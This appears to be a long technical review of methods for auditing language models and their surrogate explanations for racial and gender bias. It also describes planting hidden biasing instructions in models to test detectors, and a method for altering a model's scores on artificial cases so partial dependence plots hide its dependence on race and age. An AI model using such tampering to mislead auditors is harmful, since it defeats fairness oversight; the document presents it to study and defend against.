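One set of templates contained sentences such as "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage". Most of the ten models wrongly labelled the White versions negative more often than average, and all ten wrongly labelled them positive less often than average. The second set contained neutral job descriptions, such as "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." For the OPT, Llama-3 and Mistral models, the excess of negative labels was close to zero on this set, but every model still gave the White versions fewer positive labels. The third set gave similar but somewhat smaller gaps. Sentences about African Americans often showed the same pattern as those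 about White people. Six models that classified the first set from a prompt, without fine-tuning, gave similar but noisier results.

Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are biased against White people, and suggest markedness as the cause. They found similar irregularities for the unmarked groups in gender and sexuality, but a proper test would require training a language model from scratch on text that marks every group consistently. Connotation could also explain part of the result. "A splendid show of White heritage" could describe a white-nationalist rally, while the same phrase with "Hispanic" suggests a festival. The job descriptions don't have these connotations, so the shortage of positive labels there favours markedness or some other general cause.

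One remedy they propose is to add a version that leaves the attribute out. Suppose a loan model's score for "bad" is 0.40 when the application does not mention race, 0.44 when it says the applicant is Black, and 0.46 when it says the applicant is White. Comparing the two stated versions suggests that the model slightly favours Black applicants. But if White applicants seldom mention their race and Black applicants sometimes do, comparing 0.44 with 0.40 is closer to what happens in practice, and it suggests that the model favours White applicants. The model may also treat an applicant of unstated race as probably White, so the version that omits race is not a neutral baseline. Whether the attribute is mentioned should matter less on a form that asks everyone for their gender, as in the German credit profiles.

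### Dialect and rewritten texts

Dialect affects the wording of a whole text, so it can't be varied by filling in a blank. Tonneau and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to translate prompts into African American Vernacular English, turning "I have had tremors for a week" into "I been having tremors for a week". A native speaker reviewed all 546 translated components of the prompts and corrected two. An automated check showed that the translation preserved every number in all 14,440 pairs of prompts and did not change their typical length.

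The translation also changed "Chicago" to "Chi-Town" and "bruising" to "bruizin'", and it lowered the estimated reading level by 0.65 of a US school grade. A model might respond to the misspelling as a sign of carelessness. The version for White users was the original prompt in standard English, with no matching edit, so the comparison includes every effect of the translation. The dialect is also an imperfect indicator of race, because some Black Americans don't speak it and some people of other races do.

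The most flexible procedure is to ask a language model to rewrite the whole text, changing one attribute and nothing else. The model often corrects spelling too, and may alter the length or tone. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the effect of these extra changes as well as that of the attribute.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. They studied reward models, which score the answers of other language models during training. Write R for the score and Re(y, w) for a rewrite of text y that gives the attribute the value w. For a text that originally has the attribute (w = 1), the two estimates of its effect are

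$$\delta_{\text{single}} = R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$$

$$\delta_{\text{double}} = R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$$

The second estimate compares two texts that have both been rewritten. In one experiment, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the score. Reber and colleagues added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, and the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

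Let τ be the true effect of the attribute on the score, and let u, b₁ and b₂ be the contributions of the text's style in the original, after the first rewrite and after the second. The single estimate is τ + u − b₁, and the double estimate is τ + b₂ − b₁. Reber and colleagues proved that the double estimate is right on average if the rewriter's unintended changes have the same distribution in both directions, so that b₁ and b₂ have the same mean, and if these changes add to the score without altering the effect of the attribute.

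Both assumptions are doubtful for race and gender. Suppose a rewriter polishes every text, which raises the score by 0.05, but also writes more informally when told to portray a Black applicant, which lowers the score by 0.03. Rewriting twice removes the 0.05 but leaves the 0.03 in the estimated effect of race. Reber and colleagues tested attributes such as sentiment, length and helpfulness, so their results don't show how large this problem is for demographic attributes. Double rewriting also compares only polished texts, and a cue may matter more in unpolished ones.

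An analyst can check rewrites directly. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used GPT-4o to remove specific word patterns from texts. A program tested whether each pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B, a model from a different family, judged whether the meaning had survived. If an edit failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. In a manual audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. A 6% failure rate can still matter when the effect being measured is small. If 6% of edits changed an applicant's apparent merits, and each moved the score by 20 percentage points in the same direction, the average would be off by 1.2 points, more than the 0.69-point gender gap that Cyberey and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B.

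Another check is to rewrite each text twice, changing the attribute and then changing it back. If the rewriter changed only the attribute, the twice-rewritten texts should have about the same distribution of scores as the originals. Reber and colleagues found a clear shift when they did this for sentiment. The check can reveal a problem without anyone guessing what else the rewriter changed, but it can miss changes whose effects cancel.

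### Do different cues measure the same thing?

If names, dialect and explicit statements all signal race, audits that use them should agree. A measurement has *construct validity* if it measures the concept it is meant to measure. Psychologists test this by checking whether different measures of one concept agree (convergent validity) and whether measures of different concepts differ (discriminant validity). Tonneau and colleagues applied both tests to cues for race and gender.

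The researchers started with 501 questions that people might ask a chatbot and expanded them to 4,440 about whether to seek medical care, 5,000 about what starting salary to ask for, and 5,000 about whether something was illegal. A physician had confirmed that the right medical advice did not depend on demographics. They then added cues about the user's identity, using first names from three lists, dialect, earlier conversations from two datasets of real users, and 23 explicit descriptions, such as "a Black male". Names and descriptions appeared in a short memory note about the user. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 with its reasoning disabled on the resulting set of about 14.8 million prompts.

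For each question p, cue c and group g, they calculated how far the cue moved the average answer:

$$d_{c,g}(p) = \bar{f}(p \text{ with cue } c \text{ for group } g) - \bar{f}(p \text{ without a cue})$$

They then correlated these shifts across questions. For race, the shifts agreed closely within a type of cue, even when two lists had hardly any names in common.

| Cue | Same group, different list or dataset | Black and White, same cue | Black users whom Llama-3.1-8B identified as Black |
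|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.8–11.5% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.13–1.7% |
| Explicit description | – | 0.89 | 99.4% |
| Dialect | – | – | 14.8% |

Correlations between types of cue were weaker, averaging 0.84 between names and explicit descriptions, about 0.7 between earlier conversations and other cues, and 0.49 between dialect and other cues. Overall, shifts for the same group under different types of cue correlated at 0.66, compared with 0.98 for different groups under the same cue. The type of cue therefore mattered more than the group it was supposed to signal. The results for gender were similar.

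These correlations are easy to overinterpret. If Black names lowered every score by 0.05 relative to White names, the two sets of shifts would correlate perfectly. Much of each shift may come from the format, since a memory note or a long conversation can change an answer regardless of whom it describes. Suppose the format's effect varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.10, and each group has its own independent effect with a standard deviation of 0.01. The correlation between the groups' shifts is then 0.10²/(0.10² + 0.01²) = 0.99. A shared format could also explain why names and explicit descriptions, which both appeared in memory notes, agreed better than most pairs.

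Comparisons between groups are more informative because, except with dialect, the format is the same for both groups and its effect largely cancels. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. The ratio was usually close to 1 when the cue was a name or an earlier conversation, but often not when it was dialect or an explicit description. When giving legal advice, Llama-3.1-8B was less likely to give Black users a favourable answer, by an amount that varied with the cue. GPT-5.2 favoured Black users with some cues and White users with others on the same legal questions, so an auditor who used a single cue could have reported a bias in either direction.

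Random variation does not explain the differences between cues. In a follow-up with GPT-5.2, the share of users advised to seek medical care ranged from 72% to 92% across the eight conditions, and the average recommended salary ranged from $81,700 to $93,600. When the researchers repeated each condition five times, the largest standard deviations were 1.3 percentage points for medical advice and $676 for salary.

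This is partly because some cues barely signal race. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to guess the user's race, it nearly always answered "White" unless the prompt stated otherwise. Its guesses predicted its advice better than the intended race did, but a guess in words is only indirect evidence of what the activations encode. The names in Morla and colleagues' study conveyed race much more reliably, perhaps because they included surnames. Reading level also predicted the advice, independently of race, and earlier conversations raised it by about five school grades.

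Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reached a similar conclusion from 10.5 million responses by seven models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o mini. Average answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, higher than in Tonneau and colleagues' study. This is probably because Weeber and colleagues compared the answers themselves, and a question with an obvious answer gets the same one under any cue. Group differences varied much more between cues. Of 24 combinations of task and attribute, one showed a significant difference when the name was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), nine did with real users' earlier conversations, and 20 did when the user stated the attribute. On two tasks, stating the user's race reversed the Black–White difference that earlier conversations had tended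 to produce.

### What a measured "effect of race" is an effect of

An input substitution test with names can establish the causal effect of the names on the score, but attributing that effect to race requires assuming that the names differ in nothing else that affects the score. The result can matter even without that assumption. If a lender's files contain names and the model rates people called Lakendra as worse risks, those people are worse off whether the model is responding to race, class or the rarity of the name. But if the lender removes names before running the model, we learn little about its decisions from the result, and dialect in the applicants' letters may matter more.

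Averaging over many names reduces the influence of each name's peculiarities. Suppose the effects of names within each group vary with a standard deviation of 0.03. A comparison of one Black name with one White name then has a standard error of 0.03 × √2, or about 0.042. With 50 names in each group, the standard error falls to 0.006. But if the Black names also suggest a lower social class on average, a longer list does not reduce the effect of class. Removing that effect requires a different design, such as choosing names that people rate as similar in class. Tonneau and colleagues recommend controlling for such confounders, including features of the text such as reading level.

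Averaging over different types of cue is less informative than reporting a separate result for each, because the average depends on how the cues are weighted. Suppose names raise the score for Black applicants by 0.02 and dialect lowers it by 0.06. The average is −0.02 with equal weights, but +0.012 if names get 90% of the weight. If a lender needs a single figure, the weights should reflect how often each cue appears in its files. Tonneau and colleagues also recommend cues that occur in real use, but note that researchers know little about how common each one is.

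Testing more groups tends to widen the range between the highest and lowest group scores, even when the cue has no effect. With six groups and normally distributed noise, that range would then average 2.25 times the difference between two runs of the same prompt. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared these two quantities, got a ratio of about 2.4, and took it as evidence of substantial disparity. The correct comparison is with the range expected from six runs of an identical text.

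## What have surrogate models shown about language-model outputs?

A global surrogate describes the effects of all the chosen inputs together, in a formula or list of rules that a person can read, whereas an input substitution test or a partial dependence calculation measures the effect of one input at a time.

### Fitting a surrogate

For their study of cardiovascular risk, Han and colleagues chose inputs such as age, sex, smoking and blood pressure, but not race. They gave each input a probability distribution and drew the 20,000 simulated patients' values from these distributions, each input independently of the others. The linear regression that they fitted to the language models' answers had the form

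$$\text{risk} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{age} + b_2\,\text{male} + b_3\,\text{diabetes} + \dots$$

The usual last step is to test the formula on cases that weren't used to fit it, but Han and colleagues reported only how well it fitted the cases they had used.

In these regressions, being male adds 6.2 percentage points to GPT-4's estimate, 3.1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 2.9 to Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Sex is an established risk factor, so a positive coefficient is not a sign of bias, but its size differs between the models. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may give quite different coefficients.

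Half of the simulated patients had atrial fibrillation and half had chronic kidney disease, compared with about 1% each in the data Han and colleagues analysed from UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. They argue that these proportions should not affect the coefficients in a large enough dataset. But if the inputs interact, the choice of patients does affect the coefficients, as it affects partial dependence.

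The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. Each language model answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of zero, which makes repeated answers nearly identical, but the regression counted all 200,000 answers as separate observations. If the ten answers were exactly the same, the correct intervals would be √10, or about 3.2, times as wide. This would make little difference for sex or diabetes, but it matters for uric acid, where Han and colleagues highlight a negative coefficient for Gemini (−0.046, interval −0.071 to −0.021) because it contradicts medical knowledge. The wider interval would run from about −0.125 to 0.033, which includes zero.

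### What a coefficient estimates

In a linear surrogate without interactions, the partial dependence on any input is a straight line. Write the surrogate as g(x) = b₀ + Σ bⱼxⱼ. Setting input S to the value v in every case and averaging gives

$$\text{PD}_g(v) = b_0 + b_S v + \sum_{j \neq S} b_j \bar{x}_j$$

Only the term b_S v changes with v, so the slope is the coefficient b_S. If the surrogate also contains a product term b_SC x_S x_C, the slope becomes b_S + b_SC x̄_C, which depends on the average of the other input.

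This is the partial dependence of the surrogate, not of the language model. The two agree closely in one important case. Suppose S is a two-valued attribute, such as sex, and the researcher draws it independently of all the other inputs. With enough cases, least squares then gives

$$b_S = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_S = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_S = 0] = \text{PD}_f(1) - \text{PD}_f(0)$$

Here f is the language model's own answer. The result holds even if the surrogate fits badly, because the estimated effect of an input that is uncorrelated with the others can't include their effects. So 6.2 points is a sound estimate of the average effect of sex on GPT-4's answers for these simulated patients, but it may be a poor estimate for a particular patient or for a healthier population.

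Age is different because it takes many values. Its coefficient is the slope of the best straight line through the data, so it would not show that a risk estimate rose to 70 and then levelled off. With real files, where inputs are correlated, even the coefficient of a two-valued attribute depends on whether the formula has the right form.

### Measuring fidelity

The most common measure of fidelity for numerical scores is R²:

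$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\right)^2}$$

R² equals 1 if the surrogate reproduces every answer and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the language model's average answer. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) uses R² alongside measures of average error. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often report the share of cases where the surrogate and the language model agree.

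Han and colleagues' regressions had an R² of 0.68 to 0.88 for cardiovascular risk. With about 20 coefficients and 20,000 patients, the R² would be almost the same for new patients drawn from the same distributions, but it might differ for real patients. The coefficients for GPT-4 give a healthy 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, with blood pressure of 120/80 and normal blood tests, a ten-year risk of about −8%. GPT-4 itself is unlikely to give a negative risk, but the regression can because it adds the same number of points for each factor at every level of risk.

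A surrogate with a respectable R² can also miss a large effect of a sensitive attribute. In the hiring example, the model scores women 0.20 higher than men for nursing posts and 0.20 lower for engineering posts. If experience also shifts the scores, with a standard deviation of 0.15, it contributes 0.15² = 0.0225 to the variance, while the interaction between gender and job contributes 0.10² = 0.01. With equal numbers of each gender and each job, a linear surrogate captures only the effect of experience and gives gender a coefficient of zero. Its R² is still 0.0225/0.0325 = 0.69, within the range that Han and colleagues report.

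A surrogate can also be an open language model that stands in for a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that models can make matching predictions even when different inputs drive them. It recommends checking a surrogate at the level of the claim a researcher wants to make. For a claim about gender, that means checking whether changing the gender cue shifts the surrogate's score by the same amount as the closed model's.

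A surrogate can also be trained on such changes directly. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a second neural network to match a model's outputs on ordinary restaurant reviews. They also trained it to predict what the model would output if a review were edited so that, for example, the food was bad instead of good, using only the original review and a marker for the change. Their networks achieved the best results at the time on a benchmark of such edits. The same method could use pairs of loan applications that differ in the applicant's gender, but the surrogate would be another neural network, with no readable coefficients.

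#### A test on held-out choices

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, provide a good example of testing a surrogate on new cases. They asked GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B to choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For each model, setting and theme, they fitted a logistic regression to the choices in 400 problems:

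$$\log\frac{p_A}{1 - p_A} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \beta_j d_j$$

Here p_A is the probability of choosing option A, and d_j is how far A is ahead of B on attribute j, on a scale from −2 to 2. On 100 new problems, the regressions predicted 80.4% of the choices. Giving every attribute the same weight was about 11% less accurate.

The score of 80.4% is close to the maximum possible for a method that makes one prediction per problem, because the language models' own answers were inconsistent. When a problem was repeated, or its options and attributes were reordered, two of a model's answers agreed only 73% of the time on average. If a model picks its usual answer with probability p, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and 73% agreement corresponds to p = 0.84. Always predicting the usual answer would then match about 84% of the choices, and no other single prediction could do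 better. Fidelity scores for sampled answers are hard to interpret without an estimate of this maximum.

The regressions were also better than the language models at identifying which attributes affected the choices. When asked which attribute mattered most, the models named the one with the largest contribution in the regression 61% of the time. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the two differed and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the regression's attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the model's changed it in 36%. None of the attributes was demographic, but the result is a reason not to rely on a model's statement that gender played no part in its decision.

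### Race in estimates of kidney function

Han and colleagues' second experiment provides the clearest finding about race from a surrogate. Doctors estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how fast the kidneys filter blood, from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Medical societies have since rejected this adjustment, and a 2021 version leaves race out.

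Han and colleagues simulated 20,000 patients with a creatinine level, age, sex and race (Black or White), and asked each language model once for every patient's GFR. The prompt stated race outright, as in "58 year old White female". They fitted the same type of formula as the medical equation:

$$\text{GFR} = \mu \cdot \min\left(\tfrac{c}{\sigma}, 1\right)^{\beta_1} \cdot \max\left(\tfrac{c}{\sigma}, 1\right)^{\beta_2} \cdot \gamma^{\text{age}} \cdot \delta^{\text{female}} \cdot \varepsilon^{\text{Black}}$$

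Here c is the creatinine level, σ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and ε is the race multiplier. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so an ordinary linear regression can estimate the coefficients. R² ranged from 0.84 to 0.96. For each language model, the 95% interval for ε extends no more than 0.005 to either side of the estimate.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2009 equation |
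|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for Black patients (ε) | 1.153 | 1.227 | 1.008 | 1.159 |
| Coefficient for women (δ) | 1.187 | 1.054 | 1.056 | 1.018 |
| Woman's GFR relative to a man's, same age, race and creatinine (0.9 or more) | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

GPT-4 therefore raised its estimates for Black patients by about as much as the abandoned equation did, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised them by considerably more. Gemini 1.5 Pro barely changed them. These differences can affect diagnosis, because a GFR below 60 is a standard sign of chronic kidney disease. If Claude gave a White patient an estimate of 55, the formula implies that it would give a Black patient with the same blood test result 55 × 1.227 = 67, and the disease could go unnoticed.

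Because race was independent of the other inputs, ε reliably gives the average effect of race for these patients, even where the formula fits imperfectly. The coefficient for women, δ, is easier to misread because sex also enters the formula through σ. A coefficient gives the whole effect of an attribute only if the attribute appears nowhere else in the formula. For creatinine levels of 0.9 or more, being female multiplies the estimate by δ × (0.9/0.7)^β₂. With GPT-4's δ of 1.187 and β₂ of −1.054, this comes to 0.91, so the estimate is 9% *lower* for a woman even though δ is above 1.

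The models may have learned the race multiplier from the 2009 equation and discussions of it, which are probably common in their training text. But GPT-4 was not simply applying the equation, because it reduced its estimates for women much less than the equation does. The prompts contained only four facts, one of which was race. A model reading a full clinical note might rely on race less, or might infer it from something else.

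A further experiment on lung function shows why a single coefficient for race can be inadequate. Han and colleagues fitted separate regressions for men and women. GPT-4 reduced its estimates of the total volume of air that a person can breathe out by 0.013 litres for Black men and 0.162 litres for Black women. A single regression on both sexes would have given a race coefficient of about −0.09, which describes neither group. For the volume breathed out in the first second, the reduction was larger for Black men, at 0.263 litres, than for Black women, at 0.074 litres. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced its estimates of total volume by more than GPT-4 did, by 0.438 litres for Black men and 0.357 litres for Black women.

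### Clustered answers and smooth surrogates

The language models' estimates probably clustered around particular values, while the surrogates' varied smoothly, because a language model writes a number as text. At a temperature of zero, it writes the most probable digits, which can stay the same while the probabilities behind them shift. Suppose "9.5%" is the most probable answer for a patient and "14.1%" the second most probable. As the patient's blood pressure rises, the answer stays at 9.5% until 14.1% becomes more probable, then jumps to 14.1%. A linear regression can't reproduce such jumps, because it adds a little risk for each extra unit of blood pressure.

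The surrogate's smoothness is an error when the aim is to explain the language model, although Han and colleagues count it as an advantage, and for a risk calculator it probably is. Suppose a clinic offers treatment when the estimated risk is above 10%. According to the surrogate, being male adds 6.2 points to GPT-4's estimate for every patient. The same average could arise if changing the patient's sex to male made no difference to half of the answers and raised the other half by 12.4 points, but the treatment decisions would be quite different. Where a model provides token probabilities, a researcher could fit the surrogate to the probability-weighted average of the possible answers, which changes more gradually, but the clinic never sees that average.

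This problem may not show up in the overall distributions. GPT-4's direct estimates of GFR had a mean of 111.7 and a standard deviation of 31.9, and its surrogate's estimates had a mean of 111.0 and a standard deviation of 31.8. Reassigning the surrogate's estimates to patients at random would destroy its fidelity without changing these figures, so fidelity has to be measured case by case.

### Fidelity to the model and accuracy about people

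Han and colleagues also tested their cardiovascular surrogates on 357,113 people in UK Biobank, 22,866 of whom had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The GPT-4 surrogate ranked people by risk slightly better than two established medical scores, with a concordance index of 0.736 compared with 0.727 and 0.720. (The index is the proportion of comparable pairs in which the person who fell ill sooner had the higher score.) Han and colleagues take this as confirmation that the surrogate is relevant. The result shows that the formula is useful for ranking patients, but not that it describes GPT-4, because any sensible weighting of age, smoking and blood pressure will rank them fairly well.

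High fidelity does not guarantee accuracy either. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical outcomes. Some surrogates matched the network's predictions with a high R² but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases, they predicted the outcome worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

A regression can also describe people's judgements instead of a language model's. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) studied prompts that ask a model to rate a text as a person with given characteristics would. The sensitive attribute belongs to an imagined reader, not to someone the model is judging. They tested five open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on five tasks, including rating a text's toxicity or politeness, and compared the models' answers with human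 annotators' answers.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the annotators' labels, not to model outputs, to see which characteristics mattered to people. They ranked the attributes by importance, then compared this ranking with how well each model agreed with the annotators when the prompt mentioned each attribute. The 25 correlations, one for each model and task, ranged from −0.60 to 0.57, and none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that there is no relationship, because two of the tasks had only five attributes. With five attributes, an exact test gives a significant result at the 5% level only if the two rankings match perfectly or are perfectly reversed.

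Including the reader's sexual orientation and political affiliation in Mistral-7B's prompt raised its agreement with annotators on toxicity from 0.276 to 0.323, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For politeness, mentioning race reduced Llama-3.2-3B's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252. Including every available attribute never gave the highest agreement. These figures measure how well the models imitated groups of people, so they don't show whether the models would treat members of those groups differently in a loan or hiring decision.

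### Rules instead of coefficients

A linear surrogate finds an interaction only if the researcher includes the right product term. Surrogates made of rules can search for interactions. The hiring scores, leaving out experience, are exactly

$$f = 0.50 + 0.20 \cdot 1[\text{woman and nursing}] + 0.20 \cdot 1[\text{man and engineering}]$$

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

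RuleFit, a method that Friedman and Bogdan Popescu published in 2008, finds such rules in two steps. It first trains many small decision trees and turns every path through a tree into a rule. It then fits a linear regression in which the rules are the inputs, with a penalty (the lasso) that sets most coefficients to zero. If v is the output to explain, X records which rules apply to which cases, and w holds the coefficients, RuleFit minimises

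$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert v - Xw \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|$$

Researchers can also use SHAP as a global method by averaging its importance scores over many cases. The averages show which inputs matter, but not at what thresholds or in what combinations.

*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Bias in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) combines the two in a method called RuleSHAP. It uses the SHAP scores to choose which inputs the trees split on, and it divides each rule's penalty by the average importance of the rule's inputs. A rule whose inputs average 0.4 in importance therefore gets a quarter of the penalty of one whose inputs average 0.1, and is more likely to be kept.

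To test these methods, Sovrano planted biases in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two Llama-3.1 models, and prompted each model to explain between 4,180 and 10,544 topics in climate action, health and gender equality. Because the methods need numbers, each model also rated every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common, positive or controversial it was. Seven other measures, including length, sentiment and readability, described each explanation.

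A program then added hidden instructions for topics with certain ratings. The simplest bias used one rating, so that topics rated 4 or below for commonality got a one-sentence explanation and more common topics got several paragraphs. The next bias combined two ratings, for example by requesting long explanations only for uncommon topics that were at least moderately positive. The hardest bias also requested convoluted language for topics rated 1, 3 or 5 for interdisciplinarity, but not 2 or 4.

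Sovrano then checked how often each method ranked the planted rule first. Each language model appears to have had 14 planted rules, so a score of 0.78 means that 11 of them came first.

| Language model | RuleFit | RuleSHAP | SHAP (inputs only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
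| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

Single decision trees scored zero for every language model. SHAP's task was easier because it only had to rank the right inputs, not state the rule. RuleSHAP averaged 0.66 on the simplest biases and 0.72 on the combined ones, but only 0.40 on the hardest.

Because the biases were planted, RuleSHAP's results could be checked against a known answer, which audits of real models lack. RuleSHAP missed nearly half of the planted rules across the five models, even though the surrogate's inputs included the ratings that triggered each bias. An auditor of a real model may not have measured the characteristic that matters. RuleSHAP also returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per language model, and an auditor who didn't know the answer would have to decide which to believe. Some rules may have been missed because a language model didn't follow the instruction to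 be biased. For Llama-3.1, interdisciplinarity and readability had a correlation of only 0.05, so there may have been little bias to find.

The planted biases were about topics rather than demographic groups. Explaining a gender-equality topic badly is different from treating women badly, so these scores don't measure how well RuleSHAP would detect a rule such as "woman and engineering" in hiring decisions. The same test would be easy to run with planted instructions about applicants.

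### Regressions on discrimination since 2023

The best-known regression of this kind for demographic groups is now mainly of historical interest. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a visa or approve a loan. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. They filled in each description with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 70 × 135 = 9,450 prompts.

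They fitted a mixed-effects regression to the log odds of "yes". For decision k, the effect of describing the person as Black instead of White is

$$\beta_{\text{Black}} + u_{\text{Black},k}$$

The first term is the average effect over all decisions, and the second is how far the effect in decision k differs from that average. The baseline was a 60-year-old White man. An effect of +1.0 would raise a probability of 50% to 73%. Because every combination of attributes appeared in every decision, subtracting the group averages gave nearly the same estimates. The estimated effects are therefore close to partial dependence differences on the logit scale.

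Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-White groups over the baseline, and it disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when names signalled them, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or telling it to ignore demographics, reduced the average effect to about 0.15, enough to change a probability from 50% to 54%.

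Tamkin and colleagues' regression included no interactions between race and gender, so it could not show whether Claude treated Black women differently from what the separate effects of race and gender would predict. It also fitted a straight line for age from 20 to 100, which would hide a preference for middle-aged people.

*Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern in regressions on decisions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch. When the prompt stated the attributes, both models tended to favour younger people, women and people with an African-American background. The largest gender gap was for GPT-3.5 in Dutch. Among requests without a near-certain answer, "female" raised the probability of "yes" by 10.6% on average. Many other requests got near-certain answers regardless of who made them, so attributes could have little effect on them.

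#### Audits of newer models

Later audits have mostly compared matched texts directly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones. Its test for race used 24,024 pairs of applications per model. Only one model favoured White-sounding names, and it also favoured male names. The racial gap reversed direction between 2023 and 2024 models, which the study links to changes in post-training. A coefficient from 2023 may therefore have the wrong sign for a newer model.

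In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found no clear effect when they sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models and varied only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. This result is fairly convincing because the same tests detected disparities that the researchers had planted, in line with their size. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. Researchers who fit a surrogate to side-by-side choices should therefore include the order as an input or randomise it.

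The null result in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* is weaker because its six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids. None of the four open-weight models showed a racial or sex difference that remained significant after correction, and the one apparent pattern seemed to come from a single name.

*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten models and found that the tests could detect bias but differed on which models were most biased. On one test of age bias, the average across models was small because some models leaned one way and some the other. Opposite biases can therefore cancel in an average over models, as they can in an average over applicants.

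Refusals are a newer problem when fitting a surrogate. In the same study, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to choose between job candidates on the basis of age. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 83% of these prompts, but only 8% of the equivalent prompts about social class. A regression would describe only the 17% of age prompts that the model answered, and those may be the ones in which age seemed least important.

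## Can a surrogate make a model look fairer than it is?

Both surrogates and partial dependence plots can make a model look fairer than it is. Sometimes this is deliberate, since a lender that has to justify its model may also get to choose the explanation. It can also happen unintentionally, if the explanation fits some groups worse than others or omits the inputs through which race affects the score. The experiments on deliberate manipulation described below all used tabular models, which take rows of numbers and categories instead of text.

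### Tampering with partial dependence

A dishonest lender could change the model's answers only for the implausible cases that partial dependence includes, such as a 25-year-old with thirty years' service. Most real applicants would get the same decisions as before, but the averages in the plot would change.

*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* describes how to do this. The attacker trains a classifier to distinguish real records from artificial ones whose inputs are independent of each other. The altered model gives its original score to any case that looks real and an invented score to any that looks artificial. Suppose that when every applicant's age is set to 25, a share λ of the cases look artificial, and the rest have an average score of ρ. If the attacker wants the plot to show the value T, the invented score has to be

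$$\gamma = \frac{T - (1 - \lambda)\rho}{\lambda}$$

For example, if T is 0.35, ρ is 0.50 and λ is 40%, then γ = (0.35 − 0.6 × 0.50)/0.4 = 0.125. If only 20% of the cases looked artificial, γ would be −0.25, which is impossible for a probability. The attack therefore works best when age is correlated with other inputs.

The first test used 99,918 French car insurance records and a model that predicted the number of claims. Driver age had a correlation of 0.92 with another input, the age of the driving licence. The second test used the COMPAS data, which describe 5,855 offenders in Florida, and a neural network that predicted reoffending. The network's original plots showed lower risks for older people and for Asian and Native American people. After the attack, the plots for age and race were nearly flat, although almost all of the network's predictions stayed the same.

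The attack worked without strong correlations. In a simulation with six inputs and a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, it flattened the curve for an input that mattered and created a rising curve for one that had no effect. On average, 92% of the predictions for real cases stayed the same. The other 8% would be a serious drawback for an insurer, because those customers would get invented scores.

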